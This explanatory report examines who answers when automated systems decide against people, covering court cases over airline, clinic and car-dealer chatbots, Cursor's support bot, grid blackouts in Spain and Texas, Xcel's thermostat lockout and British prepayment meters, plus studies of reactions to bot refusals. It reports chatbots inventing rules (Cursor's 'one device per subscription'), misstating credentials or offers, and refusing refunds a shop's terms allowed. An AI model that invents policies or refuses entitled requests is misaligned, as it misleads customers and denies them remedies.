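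He also didn't decide whether a chatbot's promise can bind a company as a contract would. Moffatt won because the airline had been careless. A customer misled by a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might be unable to prove carelessness. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* proposes using apparent authority, an existing rule that binds a business when it leads a customer reasonably to believe that someone may act on its behalf. A shop that lets a chatbot handle refunds could then owe a refund the chatbot had promised, and no court would need to recognise AI as a legal person. The customer's belief would still have to be reasonable, so a promise of $1 million for a pair of boots would be unlikely to bind the shop. Companies might object that this would make them reluctant to experiment, but the article argues that letting them disclaim their chatbots' promises would encourage them to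 use poor systems.

Moffatt's chatbot offered more than the company's policy allowed. The customer with the boots was refused, and she had already bought them, so she didn't rely on the chatbot's statement when she paid. If it wrongly said that worn boots never qualify, she would normally have to base her claim on the contract of sale or on consumer law. A misrepresentation claim would fit better if she had believed the refusal and missed a deadline because of it.

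### Rulings in Germany and China

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, imposed a stricter form of responsibility on Aesthetify, a cosmetic surgery company whose chatbot had described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither holds that title. According to the judgment, published online by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company's website never claimed that they did. It had advertised other doctors on its staff as specialists, so the chatbot may have confused the directors with them.

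A consumer organisation sued under the law on misleading commercial practices. Eckert (2026) reports in *Liability for AI* that the court treated the chatbot as part of the company's business organisation, not as a third party. The court added that the company would be responsible even if it had trained the chatbot entirely on accurate data. A careful company could therefore defeat a negligence claim like Moffatt's and still lose a case like this one. The remedy also differed from Moffatt's. Aesthetify had already shut the chatbot down but had not given a formal undertaking, so the court ordered it to stop making the claims. Such an order protects future patients but pays nothing to anyone who chose a surgeon because of a false title. In June the ruling was not yet final, and the court had given leave to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

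That same month, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google had argued, much as Air Canada had, that users could check the information themselves. The court rejected this argument too, according to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026).

In January 2026 a court in China ruled for an AI developer whose tool had promised a user compensation. The user, a man surnamed Liang, had asked the tool about a university in June 2025, and it described a campus that doesn't exist. When he produced evidence, it promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the developer for nearly 10,000 yuan. Sixth Tone quotes the court's finding that the AI lacks the legal status of a person. Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations* adds that nobody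 had authorised the AI to make binding promises and that Liang had shown no real harm. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

The Canadian and Chinese decisions had different outcomes, but both required the person suing to show fault and a loss. Moffatt could prove a loss with two full-price tickets, while Liang had apparently lost little more than time. Liang was also using a general AI tool, whereas Moffatt used a chatbot that Air Canada had put on its website to answer questions about the airline's fares.

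### The login rule at Cursor

Customers can dispute a false statement only if they find out it is false. In April 2025 programmers who used Cursor, an AI coding tool from the company Anysphere, noticed that it logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support, and a chatbot named "Sam" answered by email that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", although no such rule existed.

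The customer posted the answer on Reddit, where other programmers called the rule "asinine" and said they were cancelling. One of them ran ten machines and did not want to buy ten subscriptions. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) reports that about three hours later, a company representative replied in the thread that customers could use as many machines as they liked. The company probably learned of the invented rule from the thread, since it posted the correction there and press accounts mention no internal check that caught the mistake.

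The company was by then investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. eWeek reports that it had, and that the company refunded affected users and began labelling AI-written support replies. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, quotes Cassie Kozyrkov, a former Google executive, who criticised the company for not telling customers that Sam was a bot.

The original complaint was about a software fault. An employee who didn't recognise the symptoms might have passed it to an engineer. Sam's answer presented the fault as a policy, which left customers to put up with it, pay for more subscriptions or leave. They hadn't been told the real cause, and they had little reason to ask for a person because they thought they were already writing to one.

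Publicity got quick results at Cursor, whose customers are programmers who discuss their experiences in public. It was less help to Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare start-up. She told Goldman that she had reported a different persistent error and received the same canned reply several times. She stopped using the faulty feature.

### A car dealer's offer

In 2026 Zach Giacomelli, facing a large repair bill, asked BMW Toronto to buy back the car it had sold him three years earlier. According to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, which draws on reporting by CBC News, the dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", texted him some questions and then offered 27,162.79 Canadian dollars, exactly what he still owed on the car. Soon afterwards a salesperson phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was a mistake, and that the dealership would pay $20,000 at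 most. The chatbot had used the loan balance as the purchase price after a miscommunication by an employee.

The dealership restored the offer after CBC News contacted it, and the sales manager said he wanted to "do right" by the customer. Giacomelli might not have won in court, because he had answered with a slightly higher counteroffer, which in ordinary contract law usually ends the original offer. A lawyer CBC consulted thought Giacomelli could still reasonably believe they had an agreement, because the chatbot had booked a meeting with the words "let's lock it in today at 3:30". But Giacomelli hadn't yet sold the car, so he would have found it harder than Moffatt did to prove a loss.

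Giacomelli got a true reason and a person to argue with, but no remedy he could count on without a journalist's help. According to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), an employee had spotted the error. Human review therefore worked as the dealership would have wanted, and it initially cost the customer about $7,000. His claim to that money is debatable, since the figure was an honest mistake. His stronger complaint was that he had not been told he was negotiating with a machine.

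### Refunds, fees and a hacked account

Many disputes are too small to interest a reporter. Kate Lindsay's *There is no honor fighting with a customer service bot* describes her attempt to return a bird feeder accessory to an online shop that promised refunds within 60 days. She repeatedly quoted and linked to the promise, but the shop's agent, "Sofija", kept refusing. Lindsay suspects Sofija was a bot but admits she can't be certain. The shop's published terms were excellent evidence for her claim, but she reached nobody with the authority to apply them. She doesn't mention asking her card issuer to reverse the payment (a chargeback), which might have suited this dispute well because the issuer could have compared the refusal with the shop's terms.

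A chargeback would have been less useful in Lindsay's other dispute, which was over a late fee for a rental car. On the day the car was due back, a Mexican navy ship hit the Brooklyn Bridge and traffic stopped. The rental company's chatbot made no allowance for this, and the company charged her the fee. If the contract permitted the fee, she needed someone who could waive it anyway. Lindsay contrasts this with an employee at a pet insurer who cancelled her policy when her cat died and also refunded the previous month. As far as she reports, the companies in both disputes kept the money and lost her as a customer.

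Amy Pollick couldn't present her case. Elliott (2026), in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, reports that hackers emptied her PayPal account in July 2026, costing her $125. An automated assistant told her it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer word for word. This happened four times. A company that counted offers of escalation would have recorded four, though none connected her to a person.

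Fisher reports that in January 2025 Virgin Money's chatbot told a customer not to use the word "Virgin" and threatened to end the chat. He classes this as a hallucination, but it looks more like a crude filter for offensive language, which the customer could avoid only by not naming the bank.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that financial companies' chatbots must comply with the same federal consumer finance laws as the processes they replace. The warning was guidance to the industry and did not decide any customer's claim.

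### Which disputes become known

These stories, including the less dramatic ones, come from people who took the trouble to tell them. Moffatt pursued an $880 claim for 15 months, with a refund form, a death certificate, a saved screenshot and a long email exchange. Someone with less patience might have taken the $200 coupon, and there would have been no ruling. A Cursor customer who believed Sam and paid for a second subscription would have had nothing to post on Reddit. *Artificial Incompetence* (2026), from the British complaints site Resolver, is based on a public call for stories, and people happy with a chatbot had little reason to respond.

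Successful corrections are missing too, because a customer probably won't write an article about a chatbot's refusal that an employee reversed the same afternoon. The cases therefore show how a dispute can go wrong and what sometimes fixes it, but not how often either happens or whether customers fared better with human employees.

Some details in these accounts are also incomplete or inconsistent. Fisher gives Moffatt's bereavement fare as around $760, without the taxes and charges that Rivers added. Lindsay remembers renting the car in the fall, although the ship hit the bridge in May 2025. Moffatt's case is the best documented because both sides had to submit evidence to a decision-maker, but even there nobody outside Air Canada learned why the chatbot had the wrong rule.

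## Case reports: power cuts and remote control of homes

Grid equipment records what it does, so investigators can learn far more about a blackout than Moffatt learned about Air Canada's chatbot. Automatic protection systems made most of the disconnections in the Iberian blackout of April 2025, while people ordered the power cuts in Texas in February 2021. In Colorado and Britain, companies chose to control homes remotely, and thermostats and meters carried out their commands. None of the findings on these four events shows an AI system deciding alone.

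### Spain and Portugal, second by second

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find out why. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, experts from two unaffected system operators led the panel, but its members included staff from Red Eléctrica, Spain's system operator, and the CNMC, the Spanish regulator.

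Load-shedding relays respond to falling frequency, but the trouble in Spain began with rising voltage, which is roughly the electrical pressure on the lines. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between lines and equipment without doing useful work. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces reactive power, and the voltage climbs unless something absorbs it. Generators can absorb it, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high. Generators also have relays that disconnect them before high voltage damages them. A generator that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and another generator may disconnect.

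ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing for journalists, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* give the sequence.

| Time | Event | Who or what acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two spells of oscillation; exports fall and more lines go into service to damp them | Control-room staff in Spain and France |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb as large solar and wind plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts | Mainly the plants' own controls |
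| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and the grid loses 355 megawatts | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 megawatts | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Solar and wind plants in several provinces disconnect, a loss of 928 megawatts | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts | Automatic protection |
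| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open | Automatic protection |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France shuts down and the collapse is complete | Automatic protection |

The three large disconnections removed 2,010 megawatts in 21 seconds. Load shedding then worked as designed, cutting off pumps first and then ordinary customers, but it could not stop the collapse. Its designers had planned for a shortage of generation, in which cutting demand helps. When the voltage is too high, cutting demand can raise it further because it lightens the load on the lines.

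More inertia wouldn't have prevented the blackout either. It would have slowed the fall in frequency, but voltage caused the chain of disconnections. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values".

The official scale for grading incidents wasn't built for such a fast event. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a chapter of the panel's report reposted on a legal blog as *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). This didn't count as a voltage violation because the scale counts one only after 30 seconds.

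### What the operators could do

Control-room operators could not have stopped what happened in the last 27 seconds. They had more influence over the half hour before, when some of their actions made the grid more vulnerable. They damped the oscillations by reducing exports and connecting lines, but according to Modern Power Systems these measures also raised the voltage. The voltage had at times been low during the oscillations, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors. By 12:32, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

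A person had to decide to connect the remaining reactors and then switch them in, but the first transformer tripped 57 seconds after the voltage began its final rise. Operators also lacked a live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, pv magazine reports. Having a human in the loop was part of the problem here, and the panel recommends that system operators automate their reactors. Households have no obvious reason to object.

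Most of the important human choices came much earlier, when people wrote the rules and entered the settings. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while the usual European limit is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, so the margin was at most five kilovolts. Some owners had set their protection to trip sooner than the rules allowed, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

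Spanish rules also required solar and wind plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. A plant that generated 100 megawatts and absorbed 20 units of reactive power would absorb only 10 units when its output fell to 50 megawatts, even if the voltage was already too high. Several conventional power stations did not fully meet their duty to help control the voltage, and the rules imposed no financial penalty for failing to do so.

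A few households contributed without knowing it. Data from two manufacturers show that rooftop solar systems disconnected themselves as the voltage rose, and the system operators could neither see nor control most of them. The homeowners made no decision at 12:32, because the voltage thresholds for disconnecting were already set in the inverters when they bought them.

People then spent the night restoring supply. Portugal's grid was back by 12:22 a.m. and Spain's transmission grid by about 4 a.m. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the CNMC called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had tested the whole procedure. Some power stations in the plan were out of service when the operators needed them. Although automatic devices had cut homes off, how long they stayed without power therefore depended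 partly on human preparation.

### Who answers for the Iberian blackout

ENTSO-E's briefing states that the panel did not intend to assign liability, and the CNMC repeated this to parliament, according to the record of the Congreso de los Diputados. Some press coverage nevertheless treated the panel's list of causes as a division of blame. A company can contribute to a blackout while obeying every rule, as any solar plant that followed the fixed-proportion rule did, or break a rule without affecting the outcome.

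Red Eléctrica and the large utilities each had a plausible case against the other. Red Eléctrica (2025) explained that its daily calculations assumed all generators would meet their obligations, and it has denied any wrongdoing (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*). The head of the utilities' association replied that, despite repeated warnings, Red Eléctrica had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the conventional kind best able to steady the voltage (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). The panel's findings support parts of both arguments, since some generators underperformed and the operator had too little voltage control in reserve.

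In a parliamentary inquiry, one speaker said that companies including Iberdrola had warned Red Eléctrica about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout and again that morning. The record of the Congreso de los Diputados also mentions leaked recordings of calls between control rooms. Such recordings could easily have made the staff on shift a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for people who are blamed when a system they had little control over fails, but the regulator has brought its cases against companies.

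The CNMC had opened 35 cases by late April 2026, according to Diari Catalunya's *CNMC expands blackout investigation with 15 new sanctioning proceedings*, and more than 100 by June. In October, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that it expected to close about fifty in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. As of 3 December, the first proposed fines were for minor breaches, each with a ceiling of €600,000 (Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026)). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that only three cases were in the most serious category, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and Iberdrola. Nineteen months after the blackout, Spain had no final decision on who was responsible.

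The CNMC is awkwardly placed to judge part of this dispute because it approves the technical procedures that Red Eléctrica follows. The panel wants regulators to change rules of this kind and enforce them better. A resident who believes the voltage rule was the real mistake would be complaining to the body that helped maintain it.

Large customers can go to court. *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million* (Irigoyen, 2026) describes a claim by an oil company whose refineries had to run in emergency mode. After trying to settle, Repsol sued the three utilities that supplied it for 120 million euros and named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable. Industry sources expected the wider litigation to take more than two years.

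A household has much less at stake than a company like Repsol, and less evidence to prove its losses. The Spanish consumer group OCU requested a formal conciliation with Red Eléctrica and the utilities, and a court admitted the request in September 2026. Economía Digital's *La Justicia admite la conciliación de la OCU contra Red Eléctrica* (2026) puts the likely payment at about €17 for an urban home that lost power for 12 hours. Repsol's claim is about seven million times that amount. A lawsuit over €17 isn't worth bringing, so households depend on organisations to act for them.

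In the 2025 blackout, the average customer in Portugal lost about 10 hours of supply and got no automatic compensation, because the rules exclude exceptional events. The Portugal Brief's *Each Electricity Customer Lost About 10 Hours to the 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports that compensation for other long power cuts doubled that year, to €2.1 million. Executive Digest's *Apagão ibérico* (2026) reports that a Portuguese consumer association has sued Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, in Portugal on behalf of Portuguese consumers. These consumers had no vote or contract in Spain that would have let them object to its voltage limits beforehand, and during the blackout many people in both countries couldn't make a phone call.

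### Texas: ordered cuts

In February 2021, a severe winter storm in Texas froze power stations and gas equipment while demand for heating soared. At about 1:20 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT, the system operator, ordered utilities to start cutting customers off. Its staff had minutes to act at first, though they later had days. They kept raising the amount of power cut, which reached 20,000 megawatts that day. The joint inquiry by the federal regulator FERC and the standards body NERC called it the largest manually controlled load shedding in US history.

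Frequency fell to 59.302 hertz during the night, 0.002 hertz short of triggering the first automatic load-shedding relays in Texas. It spent more than four minutes below 59.4 hertz. After nine minutes at that level, power stations' own protection could have begun to disconnect them, perhaps causing a total blackout that would have taken weeks to repair. The people who ordered the cuts probably prevented something worse. But the outages that followed still resulted from human orders, which utility staff carried out with the help of switching software.

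ERCOT based each utility's cut on its share of demand, and the utility chose which circuits to disconnect. Utilities spared hospitals and emergency services. They also had to keep other circuits connected because their automatic relays might be needed if the frequency dropped again. The remaining circuits were often too few to share the outages fairly.

Suppose a utility has 8,000 megawatts of demand and must cut 3,500. If 2,000 megawatts are on protected circuits and another 2,000 are on circuits held back for the relays, the whole cut must come from the remaining 4,000, leaving seven-eighths of those customers without power at any moment. Even with perfect rotation, each of those homes would get only three hours of electricity a day. Rotation is also harder in cold weather, because a cold home draws an unusually large amount of power when it is reconnected. Many utilities stopped rotating,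 so some households went without power for days while others never lost it.

More than 4 million homes and businesses lost power in the Texas winter storm, according to E&E News' *Texas grid operator can’t be sued over deadly winter storms*. The state health department later attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. *Frozen Out in Texas*, a 2021 study by Carvallo and colleagues based on nighttime satellite images, found that areas with a high share of minority residents were more than four times as likely to go dark as mostly white ones. Satellite images can't show why utilities cut power to some circuits and not others. A neighbourhood may have kept its power because it had a hospital nearby, for example. But the finding is still a good reason to ask utilities how they chose which circuits to cut, even if they didn't intend the disparity.

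The lists also left out many sites that produced or moved natural gas, because the companies running them had never registered them as critical, which they could have done months earlier by filling in a form. Utilities therefore cut power to these sites, which reduced the fuel available to power stations and made the shortage worse.

A Texan who depended on medical equipment could register with the utility in advance, but registration didn't guarantee an uninterrupted supply. Few other residents could have contested their place on a list they had never seen. During the storm, a caller might have reached an employee who understood that a family was freezing but couldn't reconnect one house on a circuit that had to stay off. The remaining way to contest the decision was to go to court.

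### What became of the Texas lawsuits

Thousands of Texans sued, but the case that decided whether they could sue ERCOT arose from two disputes between companies, neither of which concerned which homes lost power. According to the Texas Supreme Court's summary (2023), CPS Energy, San Antonio's municipal utility, alleged that ERCOT had unlawfully underpaid it after other market participants defaulted. Panda Power Funds, a group of power plant developers, said it had lost money by relying on ERCOT's inaccurate demand forecasts.

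In June 2023 the court ruled that ERCOT, though legally a private nonprofit corporation, has sovereign immunity, which largely protects a government from being sued without its consent. The justices agreed unanimously that ERCOT was part of the government but split 5 to 4 on immunity (Community Impact, 2023). According to The Texas Tribune's *ERCOT can’t be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023), the ruling would probably free ERCOT from the residents' claims over deaths, injuries and damage unless their lawyers found another way to pursue them.

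Chief Justice Nathan Hecht based the decision partly on the state's control over ERCOT and "its accountability to the state". A reasonable argument for the decision is that damages for a whole state could bankrupt a non-profit organisation, and its customers would probably end up paying. But ERCOT's accountability to the state doesn't give a resident a hearing or an answer. She would have to persuade a legislator or the Public Utility Commission to take an interest.

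That day, lawyers told The Texas Lawbook that suits against individual energy companies would go ahead, but those suits have also done badly. In December 2023 a Texas appeals court held that companies running power stations owed retail customers no legal duty to keep electricity flowing, because they sold it on a wholesale market.

The suits against the utilities that owned the local wires came closest to challenging the choice of which circuits to cut. The utilities' approved terms of service sharply limit what customers can claim for an interruption. The remaining claims were for intentional nuisance and for gross negligence, which in Texas requires an extreme risk that the company knew about and consciously disregarded. In June 2025 the Texas Supreme Court dismissed the nuisance claims for good. It found that the residents hadn't alleged enough to show gross negligence but allowed them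 to try again with more detailed allegations.

Conscious disregard is difficult to prove without access to the utility's records. A resident can prove that her power was off for three days while an empty office tower stayed lit. But she would also need to know what the utility's staff understood about the risk and whether they had a workable alternative, and the utility holds that evidence.

Courts limited utilities' liability long before AI became a concern. In New York's 1977 blackout, a 77-year-old tenant named Julius Strauss fell on the dark stairs of his apartment building. The state's highest court held in 1985 that the utility, Consolidated Edison, owed him no duty on those stairs because his landlord had the contract for lighting them. The court wanted to avoid crushing liability to millions of people. A grocery chain that had its own contract with Consolidated Edison had earlier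 won damages over the same blackout by proving gross negligence.

### Colorado: 22,000 locked thermostats

On 30 August 2022, when temperatures in the Denver area reached about 90 degrees Fahrenheit (32 Celsius), Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada. The thermostat displayed a message that it was locked because of an "energy emergency", and it stayed at 78 or 79 degrees (about 26 Celsius). Talarico told Denver7 that he could normally override such a message (*Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*).

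The utility, Xcel Energy, confirmed that 22,000 customers had lost control of their thermostats for hours. The customers had joined AC Rewards, a voluntary scheme that paid a $100 credit for enrolling and $25 a year. Its terms let them override ordinary adjustments but not those made in a declared emergency, according to the Washington Examiner's *Power company restricts Denver customers’ thermostats over ‘energy emergency’* (2022). Xcel said this was the first such lockout in the scheme's six years and blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo, hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning.

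Reports differ on what share of the scheme's members were affected. WPXI gives the total membership as 22,000, while KNSI (2022) reports about 45,600 enrolled across the country. Either way, the people affected were under 2% of Xcel's 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado.

Xcel's managers had written the emergency exception, and the company relied on it that afternoon. Software then sent the settings and disabled the override. No account of the event mentions AI. The lock was a design decision that a grid emergency doesn't strictly require. Xcel could have let households leave the event by pressing a button and giving up their $25, though if enough of them did so on the hottest day, the scheme would fail when it was most needed. A narrower exception for illness would have weakened the scheme much less.

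Some customers reported indoor temperatures of 88°F (31°C). A thermostat locked at 79°F should still run the air conditioner in a house that hot, so those homes may have had a higher setting or equipment that couldn't keep up. Reviewers would need to check each home's record before deciding how much of the heat the lock caused.

Xcel's vice president Emmett Romine defended the scheme as something customers "choose to be a part of based on the incentives". Talarico said he had no idea that he could be locked out. Both may be right, because someone can agree to a term and forget it when it goes unused for six years. Before the event, customers could read the terms and decline the credit. During the lock, they could not adjust their thermostats, and objecting meant finding an employee who could release a single thermostat, if Xcel had given anyone that power. Afterwards, they could complain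 to the company or the state's utility commission, or leave the scheme, which gave them more options than households that lose power when a relay trips.

It is harder to establish what changed. In August 2025, on another hot day with high demand, Xcel Energy (2025) asked customers to set their thermostats to 78 degrees or higher and postpone using large appliances. A brief by the Colorado General Assembly attributes that month's emergency alert to regional heat and an unrelated power plant outage. The request left the decision to each household, but it doesn't show that Xcel gave up its right to lock enrolled customers' thermostats.

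### Britain: moving a home to prepayment from an office

British households either pay for energy after using it or buy credit first through a prepayment meter. Before smart meters, a utility that wanted to move an indebted customer to prepayment had to send someone to change the meter, and needed a magistrate's warrant if the customer refused entry. The utility can switch a smart meter to prepayment remotely, without a visit or a warrant.

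The charity Citizens Advice estimated that utilities forced about 600,000 people onto prepayment in 2022, up from 380,000 the year before. The estimate includes both physical meter installations and remote switches. Warrants were often weak protection. The *i* newspaper reported that one court approved 496 of them in under four minutes, or less than half a second each, which left no time to ask whether anyone in the home was ill.

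In February 2023 *The Times* reported, after an undercover investigation, that debt agents working for British Gas had forced their way into the homes of vulnerable people to fit prepayment meters. The regulator, Ofgem, asked utilities to stop installing the meters involuntarily and remotely switching customers to prepayment, and courts stopped granting the warrants. Remote switching could harm customers without anyone entering their homes, since a customer who had missed the letters might learn of the change only when the heating went off.

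A utility's managers decided which debts justified moving a customer to prepayment, and its staff, or software following their rules, selected the accounts. The meter switched to prepayment on command and later disconnected the home when the credit ran out. Nobody reviewed the disconnection, though this step did the most harm to customers who couldn't afford to top up.

In November 2023, Ofgem made stricter rules a binding part of utilities' licences. Before moving a customer to prepayment without their consent, a utility must try to contact them at least ten times and make a welfare visit to the home. It must not move them at all if, for example, someone in the home needs a continuous supply for health reasons, a child is under two, or a resident is 75 or older and has no support at home. Customers moved without consent start with £30 of credit, so their supply doesn't stop immediately.

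These rules give a household more chances to contest the decision. Before the switch, the customer can tell the utility about an illness or propose a repayment plan, and a visitor may notice a problem that isn't on the account. Afterward, the customer can ask the utility to reverse the switch and, if it refuses, complain to the Energy Ombudsman, whose decision binds the utility if the customer accepts it. These steps won't restore power within the hour to someone with no credit, so customers also need a phone line with an employee who can add credit.

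Compensation took much longer. In May 2025, Ofgem announced that eight utilities would pay £5.6 million to about 40,000 customers, an average of £140 each, over prepayment meters fitted without their permission between January 2022 and January 2023. The utilities would also write off up to £13 million of debt. British Gas was not among the eight because Ofgem was investigating it separately. People who had gone without heating in the winter of 2022 waited more than two years for this outcome. It followed a newspaper investigation and a review by the regulator, and customers did not each have to win a complaint.

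## Experiments: refusals, appeals and human supervision

Jake Moffatt and Zach Giacomelli got their money because they didn't accept a company's final answer. Their cases can't show whether people object more or less when the answer comes from a machine, because nobody knows what either man would have done if he had dealt only with employees. Experiments can address this because researchers randomly assign people to deal with a machine or a person.

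### A refusal from a machine

*When Bots Say No, Customers Don’t Let Go* (2025), a brief from the management consultancy Bain, claims that a machine's refusal seems less legitimate than a person's. In its example, an employee and then a supervisor refuse a bank customer who disputes a fee, and the customer gets angry but eventually moves on. The brief argues that if a bot refuses, most people insist on reaching a human, "if only to have someone to argue with".

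Bain supports this with satisfaction scores from American bank and telecoms customers. Simple digital tasks average between 40 and 50, while complex ones sometimes score near or below zero. Bain's hypothesis is plausible, but these scores don't test it, because a complex problem such as a disputed fee might score just as badly over the phone.

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, which Science Says' *Bad news?* describes as online studies, people received offers better or worse than they expected from an AI or human agent. When the offer was worse, people dealing with the AI were more satisfied and more likely to buy. When it was better, they responded more favourably to the human. Garvey and colleagues argue that people rarely think a machine is being selfish or kind, so they neither punish it for a bad offer nor reward it for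 a good one. This fits Strawson's view that resentment depends on the ill will people see in an action.

However, a bad offer differs from a refused refund. In one of Garvey and colleagues' illustrations, an Uber passenger finds that the ride home costs three times as much as the ride out. He can take a bus instead, whereas the customer with the broken boot has already paid and thinks the shop owes her money.

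*Thumbs Up or Down*, published by Yalcin, Lim and colleagues in 2022, came closer to studying refusals. Its ten studies compared people's reactions when an algorithm or a person accepted or rejected them, for example for a loan. People reacted less positively to an acceptance if it came from an algorithm, which managers had not predicted. For rejections, the difference was smaller. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, suggested in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms* that people like to take a yes as a compliment, which is easier if a person judged them, but after a no they protect their self-esteem by blaming whoever or whatever decided. This explanation suits a loan application, or a fraud score that casts doubt on a customer's honesty, better than it suits a date check on a pair of boots.

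*Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 943 results from 327 studies with about 282,000 participants, covering research up to June 2023. On average, customers responded slightly worse to chatbots than to human employees. The correlation was −0.12, which means a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation if the two groups are the same size. The gap narrowed for chatbots, algorithms and robots when the outcome was bad for the customer. For chatbots the shift was 0.19 on almost the same scale, so an employee may have little advantage over a chatbot when a customer is refused.

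That is fairly good evidence against Bain's claim as a general rule about attitudes, but weaker evidence about what customers do. About 70% of the studies asked people to react to a described scenario, and only 8 of the 261 chatbot results measured behaviour rather than opinions or intentions. Most of the research also predates service chatbots built on language models.

Bain could still be right that people escalate more often after a bot refuses. A customer might resent a bot's refusal less than an employee's but still ask for a person, because a person might be able to make an exception. To separate these motives, a company could randomly assign similar refund requests to a bot or an employee, give both the same authority, and count how many refused customers ask for someone else. It would also have to check which refusals were wrong, since an objection to a wrong refusal is useful.

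The disagreement matters for how companies should handle refusals. If Bain is right, a machine's wrong refusals will tend to be discovered because customers keep challenging them. If Garvey and colleagues are right, some customers will judge the machine leniently and never complain, and the company will count them towards its containment rate. Garvey and colleagues call this a "blind spot" and ask whether it is ethical for companies to exploit it.

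Some people may have good reasons to prefer a chatbot. Gelbrich and colleagues found that chatbots compared much more favourably with human employees in embarrassing situations, such as buying an antifungal treatment. A household that has fallen behind on its electricity bill might also find it easier to tell a chatbot first, as long as it can arrange a repayment plan or transfer the customer to someone who can.

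### Angry customers and humanlike bots

Companies often give a chatbot a name and a face. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies on whether this helps when the customer is angry.

The researchers first analyzed records of 461,689 chats between a mobile phone company's bot and its customers in 2016 and 2017. Customers whose messages contained angry words gave lower ratings if they had also addressed the bot by name. The researchers took this use of the name as a sign that customers were treating the bot as human, but it is a rough measure because an angry customer may use the name sarcastically. Only 7.5% of the chats had a rating, which the researchers corrected for in their analysis.

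The experiments that followed give firmer evidence. In one, 197 people imagined that a new camera had arrived broken before a trip. Half of them read a version with shipping delays and long waits on hold, meant to make them angry. They then described the problem either to "the Automated Customer Service Center" or to "Jamie", who had a portrait and wrote in the first person. On average, angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of five and the Center 2.58. Calm participants' ratings of the two showed no clear difference.

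Disappointment seems to have been the cause, since people expected more of Jamie before the chat, though both bots performed identically. In another experiment, with 365 angry participants, the humanlike bot's disadvantage disappeared when it solved the problem or when it warned people in advance not to expect too much. Sad participants, by contrast, preferred Jamie, so a company can't assume that one design suits every upset customer.

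These studies compare bots with other bots and include no outright refusals, so they don't test whether people accept a refusal more easily from a person. In the camera experiment, the chat ended with a promise that a representative would be in touch. The results are also somewhat hard to reconcile with those of Gelbrich and colleagues, in which a humanlike appearance hurt chatbots but a name helped them, because Jamie had both. When Crolic and colleagues removed the portrait but kept the name and first-person wording, the ratings were between those for the other two versions and did not differ significantly from either.

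A more recent experiment used replies written by a language model. In *When customers know it's AI*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) took real complaints from food delivery platforms in China and Britain and asked participants to judge replies before and after learning whether a person or an AI had written them. Participants found the AI competent when the problem was routine. In emotionally charged cases, its humanlike language put them off, especially once they knew the source. Participants who knew generative AI well were more critical. But all of them were judging replies to other people's complaints.

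*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) examined a different sort of refusal, in which a model declines to answer a question. Among 478 participants who encountered such refusals, adding an explanation made no detectable difference to how confident the AI seemed. A shop should still explain its refusals, because the boot buyer needs the reason to dispute the decision.

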